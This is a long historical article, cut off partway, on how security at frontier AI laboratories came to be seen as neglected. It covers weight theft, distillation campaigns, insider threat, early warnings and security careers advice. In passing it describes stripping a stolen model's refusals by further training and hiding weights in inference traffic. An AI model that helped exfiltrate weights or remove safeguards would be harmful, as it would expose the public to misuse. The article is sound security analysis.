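# How Information Security at Frontier AI Laboratories Came to Be Recognized as a Neglected Priority

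## What an AI laboratory has to protect, and what "neglected" means

Information security at frontier AI laboratories means preventing unauthorized people from reading, copying or changing the files and know-how behind the most capable AI models. A frontier laboratory is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds models among the most capable of their time. The field is young. In 2018 a philanthropic funder wanted a security expert to work on it but could not hire one. By the end of 2026 American intelligence agencies were publicly warning that AI models were being copied, and newspapers were investigating the companies' defences.

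### Model weights

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure, called the architecture, for combining them with the text a user types. During training, thousands of processors run for weeks or months, adjusting each weight until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has both the weights and the architecture can run and alter the model on their own machines without the maker's help or knowledge.

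Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the high cost of training and pays only the low cost of running the model. RAND (2024), the American research institute, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, said these figures leave out much of the spending on talent and infrastructure. RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

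Stealing a model's weights means copying a large file, and the time this takes depends on the file's size and the speed of the connection. RAND put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Copying five terabytes takes about 11 hours at one gigabit per second, and about four and a half days at a tenth of that speed. That is much less time than the months needed to train a model, but long enough to give a defender a chance to stop the theft. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limits the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It hopes eventually to set the limit so low that its staff would very probably notice a thief before the copy was complete. Under a hypothetical cap of 50 gigabytes a day, copying five terabytes would take 100 days.

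Serving customers makes it harder to protect the weights by capping network traffic. As *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) points out, users expect to query a model an extremely large number of times a day. A lot of text therefore has to leave the servers, and an attacker who controlled the servers could try to hide pieces of the weights in that text. A cap also doesn't stop someone from stealing the drive that stores the weights.

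A company can change a leaked password, but it has no similar way to disable stolen model weights. The stolen copy works as well as the original, and the company may not notice the theft because the original is still in place. Once someone posts the file, anyone who downloads it can keep a copy indefinitely. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, though the company had not guarded the file closely in either case.

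### Know-how, and imitation without a break-in

Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for training and running a model, such as a better way to clean training data or a training recipe that reaches the same quality with fewer processors. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. On that trend, a company using methods two years out of date needs roughly eight times the computing to get the same result.

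Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a few sentences. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent such a leak.

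Stolen weights give a thief one working model at once, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen it before its inventors published would have had no new model to run, but would have had a lasting advantage in building later ones. How long such an advantage lasts varies a good deal, since rivals often find the same technique on their own.

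Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A competitor can do it too, without stealing the model's weights, by opening accounts, sending a great many questions and training on the replies.

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Each question looked innocent on its own, but Anthropic says the campaigns were recognizable because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

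The evidence for all this is Anthropic's own traffic data, which outsiders cannot inspect, and the company has a commercial stake. It also favours export controls on advanced chips and argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. The American government has since made a broader version of the same accusation. MeriTalk reported that in September 2026 three federal agencies named six Chinese companies and dated the campaigns back to at least late 2024. Officials have been more measured about how much a distiller gains. The Signal's *US warns of ‘industrial-scale’ efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026) reports that officials conceded in a White House memo that the imitations do not fully match the originals, though they cost far less to make.

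Much of the work on laboratory security has still concentrated on weights. RAND focused on them because they combine all the expensive inputs in one object, and because a large file that few people need to read in full is easier to protect than an idea.

### Who might steal, and how insiders differ

The simplest attackers are amateurs, people working alone for a few days with perhaps a thousand dollars, often for fun. Criminal groups want money and may put dozens of people and up to a million dollars into one operation. States can commit hundreds of people to a routine operation, and Nevo thought they could commit thousands of people and a billion dollars to a handful of top targets. States also have means that no criminal has, such as access to the internet's main cables and the power to break the law without consequences. RAND's report on securing model weights later sorted attackers into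 five grades along these lines.

Insider threat means theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access, or through that person's account. An insider with little hacking skill and no budget can still be dangerous, because the job provides access that an outsider would have to gain. Outsiders therefore bribe or blackmail employees, or get their own people hired. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example in which 50 employees can read the weights, and the head of the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten such employees, it is about 82%. The 98% is an illustrative guess, and real rates may be much better, but the calculation shows why security staff care so much about the number of people with access, even when they trust every one of them.

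### Harm beyond the company

The financial loss from a theft would be reason enough for an AI company to protect its model weights, but some of the harm would fall on people with no stake in the company.

A laboratory limits what customers can do with a model partly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and partly by monitoring how people use it. Someone who steals the model can run it unmonitored and remove the refusals with a little further training, which Nevo described as something practitioners already know how to do. Anthropic argues that models built by illicit distillation are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is a prediction about how rivals will behave, and Anthropic published no test of it.

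How much the theft of a model matters depends on what the model can do. In 2024 Nevo worried most about help with biological weapons, but said it was unclear whether models of that time made a real difference. By December 2026 there was a more concrete case. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* relays a Financial Times report in which US officials had disclosed that the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards that protect financial systems and national security information. The National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, although a joint statement with other officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. A careless thief could also do harm without meaning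 to, by putting the model online for anybody to download.

A sceptic can object that stolen models go out of date within months, and that people can often download something comparable for free. Nevo replied that a model's age matters for economic competition but hardly at all for abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible does not become safe when a better one exists. The objection about free alternatives is stronger. RAND accepts that the right level of protection depends partly on whether similar capabilities are already available, and describes a "lively debate" over whether some models need securing at all. This objection holds for a model that resembles what anyone can download, but much less for the first model with a particular dangerous ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard it as highly contested whether the wider spread of algorithmic insights does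 net harm or net good.

Theft could also reduce the time a laboratory has for safety work. A laboratory nine months ahead of its rivals could spend three months on safety checks and still be first. If its managers believed that a rival already had the weights, they might think the lead was gone and hurry the checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that leaked insights could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. That managers would respond by hurrying safety checks is a guess, and it assumes that they would otherwise have used the lead for safety. Security measures can also shorten the lead. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the Financial Times that isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access, among other measures, could slow a company's development of its models.

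Commercial interest gives a laboratory reason to protect only part of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that a $50 million programme would cut the chance of theft by two percentage points. The programme would save the company $20 million on average, so a company that considered only its own finances would turn it down, even though the average saving to the company and everyone else combined would be $220 million. Real companies also worry about their reputation and regulators, and some of their staff care about the public, so the true gap is probably narrower than in this example, but it does not disappear. Nevo said, when RAND (2024) released the study, that AI security had until recently been "primarily a commercial concern".

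### Neglect, recognition and protection

The term "neglected" comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. They commonly judge a problem by its importance (how much good solving it would do), its tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). Suppose a bank and a vaccine laboratory each hold a file whose theft would do equal damage, and the same measures would protect either. The bank has 500 security staff and the laboratory has two. A new recruit does more good at the laboratory, because the bank's staff have already taken the easy and useful measures.

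Information security at frontier AI laboratories is called neglected because few people and little money go to it compared with how much it matters. Banks, armies and software companies spend heavily on information security in general. A laboratory could double its security team and the problem could still become more neglected if the danger from its models grew faster than the team. The problem's tractability depends on the attacker. RAND judged in 2024 that laboratories could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states.

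Recognition happens when people able to fund, staff or require the work name it as a priority. It doesn't guarantee protection, because a company can publish a security policy without changing any of its servers. One way to trace the history since 2018 is by who called the problem a priority, since a law commits people to act and a researcher's warning does not. Another is by how many people worked on it, which is a better sign of effort, though outsiders can learn little from job titles about what people do.

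The most important measure of security is which attackers the defences could stop, but it is also the hardest to assess. There is plenty of evidence about amateurs, because defenders see tens of thousands of their attacks a year, but very little about states. Some of the experts whom Nevo's team consulted thought that ordinary good practice would keep out even the best state hackers, which he considers plainly wrong, and others thought that nothing physically possible would. A laboratory that reports no theft may have stopped every attempt or may have missed one. Hackers probably working for Russian intelligence got into American government departments through software from the company SolarWinds and were inside for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

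## Early warnings, 2014 to early 2019

Between 2014 and early 2019, several authors foresaw that states or criminals might steal AI technology, but they gave the possibility a few sentences each. They wrote far more about how much laboratories should choose to publish, and about what criminals or dictators might do with AI tools. These writings don't go as far as the common account, in which people warned well before 2020 that AI laboratories were guarding their model weights poorly.

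### Stealing a whole project

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave one of the early warnings in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. One chapter considers whether the first project to build such a machine would get so far ahead that no rival could catch up. Bostrom thought governments would probably take over a project on their own territory once they believed it was close to succeeding, and that a powerful state might try to get hold of a foreign project through spying, theft, bribery or force.

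Bostrom warned of theft by outsiders, the attackers who still worry security staff most. But he inferred that they would attempt it from how much they stood to gain, and he had in mind a project on the verge of superintelligence. No company was that close in 2014, so a company could agree with him and still see no reason to hire security staff.

### How much to publish

By 2016 the argument among safety researchers was mostly about openness. OpenAI had launched in December 2015 with a promise to share its research, and *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a year of debate over which parts of AI research should be open. Many people feared that secrecy would leave too few people with the power to build advanced AI.

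Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, first released in 2016 and published in a journal in 2017, examined what happens when laboratories choose to release source code and publish freely about algorithms and ideas. His main worry was that this openness would tighten the race to build advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. A leader that needed six more months to build and test a way of controlling its AI might then lose to a less careful rival.

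Bostrom included a toy model of how shared ideas help small groups keep up with large ones. If an AI needs k key ideas, and a lone researcher has probability p of finding each one in the time available, the researcher finds them all with probability p^k. With invented numbers, p = 0.5 and k = 5, that is about 3%. A team of three has a 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5% chance of finding each idea and a 0.875^5, or 51%, chance of finding all five, so it is about 16 times as likely to succeed. If four of the five ideas are already public, the lone researcher's chance is 50% and the team's is 87.5%, less than twice as high. He called the model too simple to be realistic.

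This arithmetic is the same however the four ideas got out, so a thief would gain as much from them as someone who read them in a journal. Bostrom did not apply the argument to theft. He came closest when he discussed governments seizing AI projects and noted that open code would leave them less to take. He also observed that staff and interns carried ideas between companies, but he treated this as a sign of the field's openness, not as a leak to stop.

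Bostrom considered that a laboratory might publish freely at first and become secretive when its research grew dangerous. He thought this would reduce trust, since a laboratory that can close whenever it likes can't credibly promise to share the benefits of its work. A laboratory can stop publishing in a day, but keeping a secret from a capable spy requires protected systems, limited access and staff who are used to both, which take much longer to put in place.

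### Theft in a report about misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), published in February 2018, came closer to the modern concern. It examined how criminals, terrorists and governments could use AI to do harm. Its 26 authors were mostly academics, with three people from OpenAI and two from Endgame, a security company. The report grew out of a two-day workshop titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford a year earlier.

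*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mostly used "security" to mean the security of people and institutions outside AI laboratories. It warned about AI that writes convincing scam emails, guides drones carrying explosives, or tailors propaganda for authoritarian governments. It mainly advised researchers to take misuse seriously, work with policymakers, and borrow methods from computer security, such as red teaming, in which experts attack an organization's systems to find weak points.

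Brundage and colleagues warned that someone who breaks into an AI-based system could steal its algorithms or trained models. Their examples were the datasets behind face recognition on social networks and an algorithm for analysing satellite images, so they were thinking more of AI already in use than of a laboratory's unreleased work. They also thought it might become common for attackers to work out a model's parameters by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleged eight years later are a related kind of attack. Brundage and colleagues also asked whether chip designers could build features into AI hardware to prevent copying.

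Brundage and colleagues doubted that anyone could prevent misuse just by restricting the spread of AI code, partly because "sufficiently motivated and well resourced actors can use espionage to obtain such code". This is the report's plainest sentence about spying on AI developers. They turned to less capable attackers, whom they hoped to hold back by making systems more secure, handling dangerous findings responsibly and making policymakers more aware of the threat. They did not conclude from the risk of espionage that laboratories should guard their code better.

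One of their proposals did connect the two subjects. They suggested investigating whether researchers might share some risky results only with organizations that met certain conditions, including effective information security. Such a rule would reward laboratories for protecting themselves.

The 2018 report contains most of the elements of the later case for securing AI laboratories, but it makes a different argument. The report may have mattered more because of who took part in it. Two of its OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic, which wrote security requirements into its policy.

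### Decisions to hold research back

In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, published a research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018). Dafoe began by asking what advice people could give a laboratory that realizes it could reach superhuman ability in fields such as hacking and military strategy within 6 to 24 months. Theft would be an obvious hazard for that laboratory, but Dafoe did not include it in his list of four sources of catastrophe, which were totalitarian rule, war between great powers, AI systems whose goals don't match human values, and competition that slowly wears those values away. Theft could contribute to at least one of these, because Dafoe thought badly aligned AI much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing, and a theft could start or tighten a race. The agenda also has a section headed "Control,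 Closing, and Securitization", which listed the closing-off of AI research among the subjects for scholars of international security.

Meanwhile, some organizations were reconsidering what they published. In its Charter, a statement of principles issued in April 2018, OpenAI committed to publishing most of its research for the time being but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in future. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that works on how to keep advanced AI under control, announced that it would keep new research private by default. MIRI was worried that its ideas could also speed up the building of dangerous systems. Neither announcement addressed protecting research from theft.

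In February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several plausible paragraphs on a given subject. It published a much smaller version but withheld the full one, fearing that if it released the full one, people would misuse it to produce fake news, impersonate others and send spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019. Critics argued about whether the danger was real or the caution was a publicity stunt.

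OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 also raised a security question, which got much less attention. The company had said publicly that it was keeping the model's weights private because they were dangerous, but anyone who copied them from its computers could have posted them and undone the decision. The later release suggests that a leak of GPT-2 would have done little harm. Security matters more for every model that a laboratory has since withheld for safety reasons, because withholding a model protects the public only as long as nobody steals the weights.

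### Security as a model for alignment research

Another group of writings from these years applied ideas from computer security to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. They are easy to mistake for warnings about laboratory security, but that was not their subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published two dialogues in 2017 on what he called the security mindset, and Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written a post called "Security and AI alignment". An engineer usually checks that a design works under normal conditions, while a good security engineer assumes that a clever opponent will look for the one condition in which it fails, and tries to build something that is safe even against tricks no one foresaw. Yudkowsky thought that people building very capable AI would need the same habit, because a powerful system searching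 for ways to reach its goal can find flaws much as an attacker would.

The threat in these essays comes mainly from the AI system and its flaws, and the system's designers are the ones who should think like security engineers. A laboratory could follow all of this advice and still leave its weights on a server with a weak password. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser cited the essays to show that security expertise might help alignment research, but they argued for protecting AI projects from thieves on other grounds.

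### What the warnings rested on

The passages on theft by Bostrom and by Brundage and colleagues are forecasts of what attackers will want and be able to do. They aren't based on examining a laboratory's defences or asking the people who ran them, and without such evidence nobody could warn that laboratories protected their weights badly. Brundage and colleagues discussed real operations, including Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and the hacking of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, and reasoned from them to AI laboratories by analogy. The analogy was sensible, since an intelligence service that breaks into a nuclear plant can presumably break into a technology company, but it couldn't show how many security engineers a particular laboratory had.

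The published record may also understate how worried people were. Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 that, as far as they knew, concern about the theft of AI technology was common among people who had studied the strategy of advanced AI for several years. If so, much of the warning took place in conversation. They had some basis for the claim, since they funded this kind of work and knew the people doing it, but they cited no references. They too predicted attacks rather than describing weak defences.

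At least one leading laboratory seems to have had an experienced security specialist by early 2017. The participant list for the Oxford workshop that February gives DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as the affiliation of Ben Laurie, an engineer known for his work on the encryption software OpenSSL. The list doesn't give his duties, so it is unclear whether he worked on protecting DeepMind's models.

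### Why nobody owned the problem

In 2018, AI laboratories had little worth stealing. Brundage and colleagues noted that AI systems performed well on only a small portion of the tasks people can do, and that researchers reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. A rival who could rebuild a result that quickly had little reason to risk a break-in, and money spent on guarding the result would have kept it secret for only about two weeks.

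Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, as Bostrom described, and sometimes released the code. He thought companies allowed this partly to attract researchers, who preferred employers that let them publish because published work built their reputations. The most capable young researchers had the most to gain, so a laboratory that locked down its research would have risked losing the people it most wanted. Brundage and colleagues thought that when companies withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance to stop a competitor from publishing a follow-up result first.

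The people outside the labs who might have pressed the issue were few, and they had many other subjects to study. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said his group had "almost a dozen" people working on every aspect of AI governance, from job losses to nuclear war. He still described the field as "in its infancy" in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. Dafoe thought people neglected the extreme risks of AI partly because the harm would fall on other countries and later generations.

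Brundage and colleagues also reported from their workshop that policymakers often lacked the technical understanding to act well, while researchers were reluctant to discuss malicious uses in case the association damaged their field's reputation, cut its funding or brought early regulation. Each problem made the other harder to fix. Preventing the theft of AI would have required both groups, as well as security engineers, most of whom worked elsewhere and had little reason to think about AI. Staff at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, were among the few people trying to bring the three groups together. They began looking for a security expert in February 2018, the month the malicious-use report came out.

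## The 2019 case for security careers, and a search that failed

In June 2019, sixteen months after Open Philanthropy began searching for a security expert, it still had none. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there on reducing global catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, described the failed search on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Writing in a personal capacity, they asked readers to consider learning information security themselves. Earlier authors had given theft a few sentences in works on other subjects, but Zabel and Muehlhauser treated it as a reason for particular people to change careers.

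### From state attackers to a career choice

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected leading AI projects to face increasingly sophisticated and well-funded attacks, including from states, as AI improved. They thought projects would need teams of highly skilled, experienced security staff to resist these attacks. Without such teams, a malicious or careless group would be more likely to steal the best technology and become the first to use AI powerful enough to transform society. Theft would also worsen races between developers, leaving less time for alignment research and testing. In a footnote, they added that fear of theft could also reduce this time for a project with a comfortable lead.

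The rest of the argument was about the job market. Good security people had plenty of well-paid offers, and few of them were thinking about catastrophic risk, so organizations that recruited in the usual way would stay short of the experts they needed. People who already worried about catastrophe could learn the missing skills and apply for the jobs. Anyone who trained and didn't find such a job would still have a lucrative profession.

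This advice depends on the shortage being real. Effective altruists often judge a job by how much better things go than if the next-best applicant had taken it. Suppose a laboratory has ten security posts. If twenty able people apply, one more applicant changes little, but if only five apply, one more fills a post that would otherwise stay empty. Zabel and Muehlhauser added that a recruit who understood the dangers of AI might do the job better than an equally skilled colleague who didn't, for instance by focusing more on attacks by states, but they gave no example of this happening.

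They also wanted security experts to do research. Some would study how AI might automate hacking and defence, and others might work on cryptographic tools for AI projects and governments that don't trust each other. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a laboratory might one day prove how it is using its computers without showing its code. They credited much of this idea to Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use.

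The more immediate problem, though, was in biology, where fear of leaks was already limiting what Open Philanthropy and its grantees could study. A researcher who studies defences against engineered diseases may write down a weakness in order to fix it, and those notes would help an attacker. The AI thefts that Zabel and Muehlhauser described were still in the future. They thought that some states were probably still running biological weapons programmes, and that states were the most likely to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy wanted an expert who could help in both biology and AI.

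### The job that stayed empty

The expert would have worked full-time to assess which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, and to help grantees put them in place. Open Philanthropy also hoped the expert would help build a field of security specialists who cared about catastrophic risk.

Senior security professionals and candidates for the job consistently told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". The best people could choose jobs that paid six to seven figures, often running large teams on interesting projects. Open Philanthropy's job offered less prestige than one at a big technology company and might do less for the expert's later career. It was also unusual, because the expert would have advised a funder and several grantees with different needs, whereas most security officers protect one organization. A cautious candidate might hesitate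 to take a job that didn't match a familiar title such as security analyst or chief information security officer.

Open Philanthropy also had its own reasons to hire slowly. Its staff knew little about the field, which made it harder to attract or recognize good candidates. A bad hire could do real damage, because the expert would see sensitive information and learn where the grantees' defences were weak. Grantees might also feel obliged to work with someone their funder had sent, despite misgivings.

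Part of the difficulty was that Open Philanthropy needed a trusted security expert to help it choose a security expert. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that if more people worried about catastrophe entered the field, some would become advisers who could judge the others. In a smaller sign of inexperience, the form for people interested in these careers was hosted by Google, and people needed a Google account to see it. One commenter expected many privacy-minded security people to give up at that point, and copied out the questions for them.

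### What the forecasts say

Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated that in 2019 there was probably demand for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise to work on reducing catastrophic risks, mostly in AI-related roles. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 people in ten years, and at least "plausible" that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply and became more sophisticated.

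These numbers are modest. Growing from 15 people to 25 over ten years requires annual growth of about 5%, and growing from 3 to 25 requires about 24%. Even 75 people is fewer than the hundreds a state can assign to a routine hacking operation.

The forecasts are also hard to check. A security engineer at an AI laboratory can stop a theft without caring about global catastrophe, and it isn't clear whether Zabel and Muehlhauser would have counted that engineer's job. They forecast demand, which includes jobs that nobody fills. Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, written years later for the same funder under its new name, Coefficient Giving, estimates that about 120 people had done significant work on a set of related problems, but it counts contributors, not jobs.

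In the comments, a reader asked why some people advised against this career. One of the two writers recalled that the main worry had been that there might be few high-impact jobs over the next couple of decades, and accepted that there would probably be fewer than in AI policy. But the writer argued that so few people were both worried about catastrophe and suited to security work that there might not be enough even if many of them chose it. This is a reasonable answer if the forecasts are roughly right, but if demand had stayed near three people, a handful of recruits would have been enough.

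### How much one empty job can show

One funder's failed search is weak evidence about the AI laboratories. A laboratory could offer a security officer a normal title and a single set of systems to protect, and its engineers could help interview candidates. It would still have to compete with high pay elsewhere, but so did every employer in the security market, and rich companies still managed to hire. Zabel and Muehlhauser did say they expected their grantees to have the same difficulty, and that some organizations would hire suitable people immediately. They didn't name these organizations, so a reader can't tell whether any was a frontier laboratory.

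They also didn't say what salary Open Philanthropy offered or how many people it interviewed. Without the salary, it is hard to tell whether the problem was a shortage of experts or an unattractive offer. A book reviewer for the RSA Conference, a security industry event, has argued that much of the supposed skills shortage comes from firms that refuse to pay market rates. Low pay probably isn't the whole explanation here, given the prestige and trust problems, but it could be a large part.

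One commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it challenging "but within the normal limits of how challenging hiring always is". The commenter guessed that anyone paying $200 an hour or more could probably find a person to advise on encrypting ordinary cloud servers, and assumed that Open Philanthropy wanted much rarer skills, such as the ability to invent new cryptographic methods.

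One of the writers replied that they mostly wanted someone closer to a security officer. This person would develop threat models, which describe who might attack (possibly a state that had singled out the organization), what they want and how they would do it. The officer would then design partly custom systems for those threats, ask the staff who used them how much inconvenience they could bear, and train them. Such a person could hand the cloud servers to a contractor. Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they had not yet met its needs. Elsewhere in the comments, the writers said that experienced experts had found it difficult to adapt their usual thinking to these unusual threats.

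This makes the claim narrower and more believable. Open Philanthropy couldn't find a senior generalist to plan against foreign intelligence services for several small organizations. Its search showed much less about whether a laboratory could hire engineers to restrict access to its files and keep its software up to date. A laboratory that neglected those basic measures in 2019 could not have blamed a shortage of people who understood catastrophic risk.

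### An expert who doubted the reason but not the career

Four months later, Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*, put the post's argument to Schneier, a cryptographer and well-known writer on computer security. He agreed that security was an excellent career for improving the world, because every other use of computers depends on it, but not that advanced AI or biology should be the reason to choose it. He said people should join "not because you're worried about the Terminator, but because you're worried about the iPhone". The theft of AI models was already a concern, along with biased algorithms and insecure devices, and he expected that solving these problems would help with the later ones.

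Schneier was asked whether a laboratory near the top of the Chinese government's list of targets could realistically protect itself. He said it was certainly practical to hire people for the job, and that Google employed a lot of them. After Chinese hackers and the National Security Agency had each broken into its systems, Google did a great deal of work to keep states out. Schneier thought it was probably now secure against most state attacks, though he said outsiders didn't know the details.

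He also confirmed a general shortage, with hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs in the United States alone. A rich, famous company can fill its posts even while smaller employers go without. A laboratory owned by Google, like DeepMind, could presumably draw on that experience, but a small independent laboratory or a biosecurity institute was in a position more like Open Philanthropy's.

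Schneier disagreed with the post most strongly about whether AI secrets could last. He said that companies tended to keep their trained models private but should assume the models would get out. Moving fast would keep them secure, he argued, since the best technology of today would be out of date in six months. Speed may be enough in commercial competition, but a laboratory loses that protection if it slows down to test a powerful system before anyone uses it, which was the situation that worried Zabel and Muehlhauser.

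He also acknowledged that attack is easier than defence. Most defenders only need to make a break-in difficult enough that the attacker turns to something else. This works for a human rights group low on a government's list of targets, but less well for a company that has what the government most wants.

### Who should learn from whom

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very challenging, mainly because the work is technically hard. Their best guess was that people should start on a strong security team at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps at an intelligence agency such as the NSA or Britain's GCHQ. One commenter doubted that junior government jobs would offer much freedom or good mentoring. One of the writers partly agreed but noted that someone with a security clearance might learn classified methods for repelling state hackers. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended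 switching to security only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

Another commenter, who had once tried to hire a security officer, suspected that it is harder to become good at security than at machine learning. If so, it might be worth persuading experienced security people to care about catastrophic risk, as well as training people who already did. But many security people the commenter knew thought these worries were mistaken.

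Some later evidence favours training. In *EA Infosec*, a 2023 invitation to a book club, the head of Google's Chrome infrastructure security team described building a team partly from strong software engineers who were interested in security. They went through an 18-month programme of reading, practice and shadowing colleagues, and the team's tasks included defending against state hackers and insiders. The team leader called it a success but gave no figures. The trainees were experienced engineers working beside Google's experts, so the example is weak evidence about a recent graduate studying alone. But it does suggest that an able engineer could have become useful to a laboratory within a couple of years of reading the 2019 post.

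### Reasoning backwards from a safe outcome

Organizations often improve their security after a break-in, as Google did. Zabel and Muehlhauser had no theft from an AI laboratory to point to, so they reasoned from an outcome they wanted, in which careful developers build powerful AI first and have time to make it safe. That would require that nobody steal the technology. Preventing theft by states would take people who understood both state hackers and the dangers of AI, and their own organization had tried to hire such a person and failed.

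Reasoning like this can reveal a gap years before it causes harm, which matters if the harm is irreversible and the people who could prevent it need years of training. The weakness is that almost anything can look essential in a long enough plan. A similar argument would support training AI specialists in hardware, diplomacy or law. Open Philanthropy's attempt to hire was therefore the most valuable part of the case, even though it was a single attempt by an unusual employer. It tested the reasoning against the job market, and if a good candidate had accepted within a month, there would have been much less reason to make the case.

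Like the earlier warnings, the post did not describe how well any laboratory was protected. It thanks staff at OpenAI and several research institutes for comments on a draft, so the writers may have known more than they published.

### What readers did

One reader wrote that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer inside Google, starting the following Tuesday. Someone later asked how the move had gone but got no answer in the thread. By December there was a Facebook group for effective altruists interested in security careers. Another commenter ran a survey to find out whether lack of money was keeping people out, and promised that Open Philanthropy's staff would see the results.

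The post also won the forum's monthly first prize of $999, which the winners asked to have donated because Open Philanthropy did not let its staff take money from its own grantees. In the comments on the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement, *EA Forum Prize winners for June 2019* (2019), one reader called the post a relatively bad choice. The reader considered it mostly an organizational announcement that mattered because it came from a major funder, and said the same text from an unknown author would have attracted little notice. One of the judges replied that they had voted for it because it pointed to a career that few had considered and that might employ many people, and that the writers' employer had played at most a small part in the decision. The critic then softened the objection. Still, a funder's statement that it would hire someone today gives readers information that a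 stranger's recommendation does not.

In 2020 the careers organization 80,000 Hours relied on the post when it included information security in a list of promising careers, but it did not make the field a priority. In 2022 Jeffrey Ladish, by then on Anthropic's security team, and the researcher Lennart Heim presented their article, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, as a follow-up to the post. Ladish had commented on the 2019 draft, so his interest in the subject predated the post's publication.

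## Career advice from 2020 to 2024

Zabel and Muehlhauser had asked the readers of one forum to consider security careers. The careers organization 80,000 Hours took up the idea in 2020 without researching it much. Two Anthropic staff members and a co-founder of Open Philanthropy later made the same argument in different ways, and by 2023 the organization had made information security one of its top recommendations.

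80,000 Hours compiled *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths* (2020) by asking six advisers which careers people undervalued. It thought information security might suit many people as well as its "priority paths", the careers it recommends most strongly. It referred readers to the 2019 post for the reasons and noted Schneier's doubts.

80,000 Hours advised that people could prepare directly for security work at a leading AI laboratory, or start in government or at a large technology company and move later. Private employers paid more, but a government job might make it easier to get a high-level security clearance. The organization suggested that beginners might do better to study real systems and enter "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately insecure computers, than to collect certificates. Anyone interested could fill in a form, and staff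 would contact them if they heard of a suitable opening.

### Arguments from inside Anthropic

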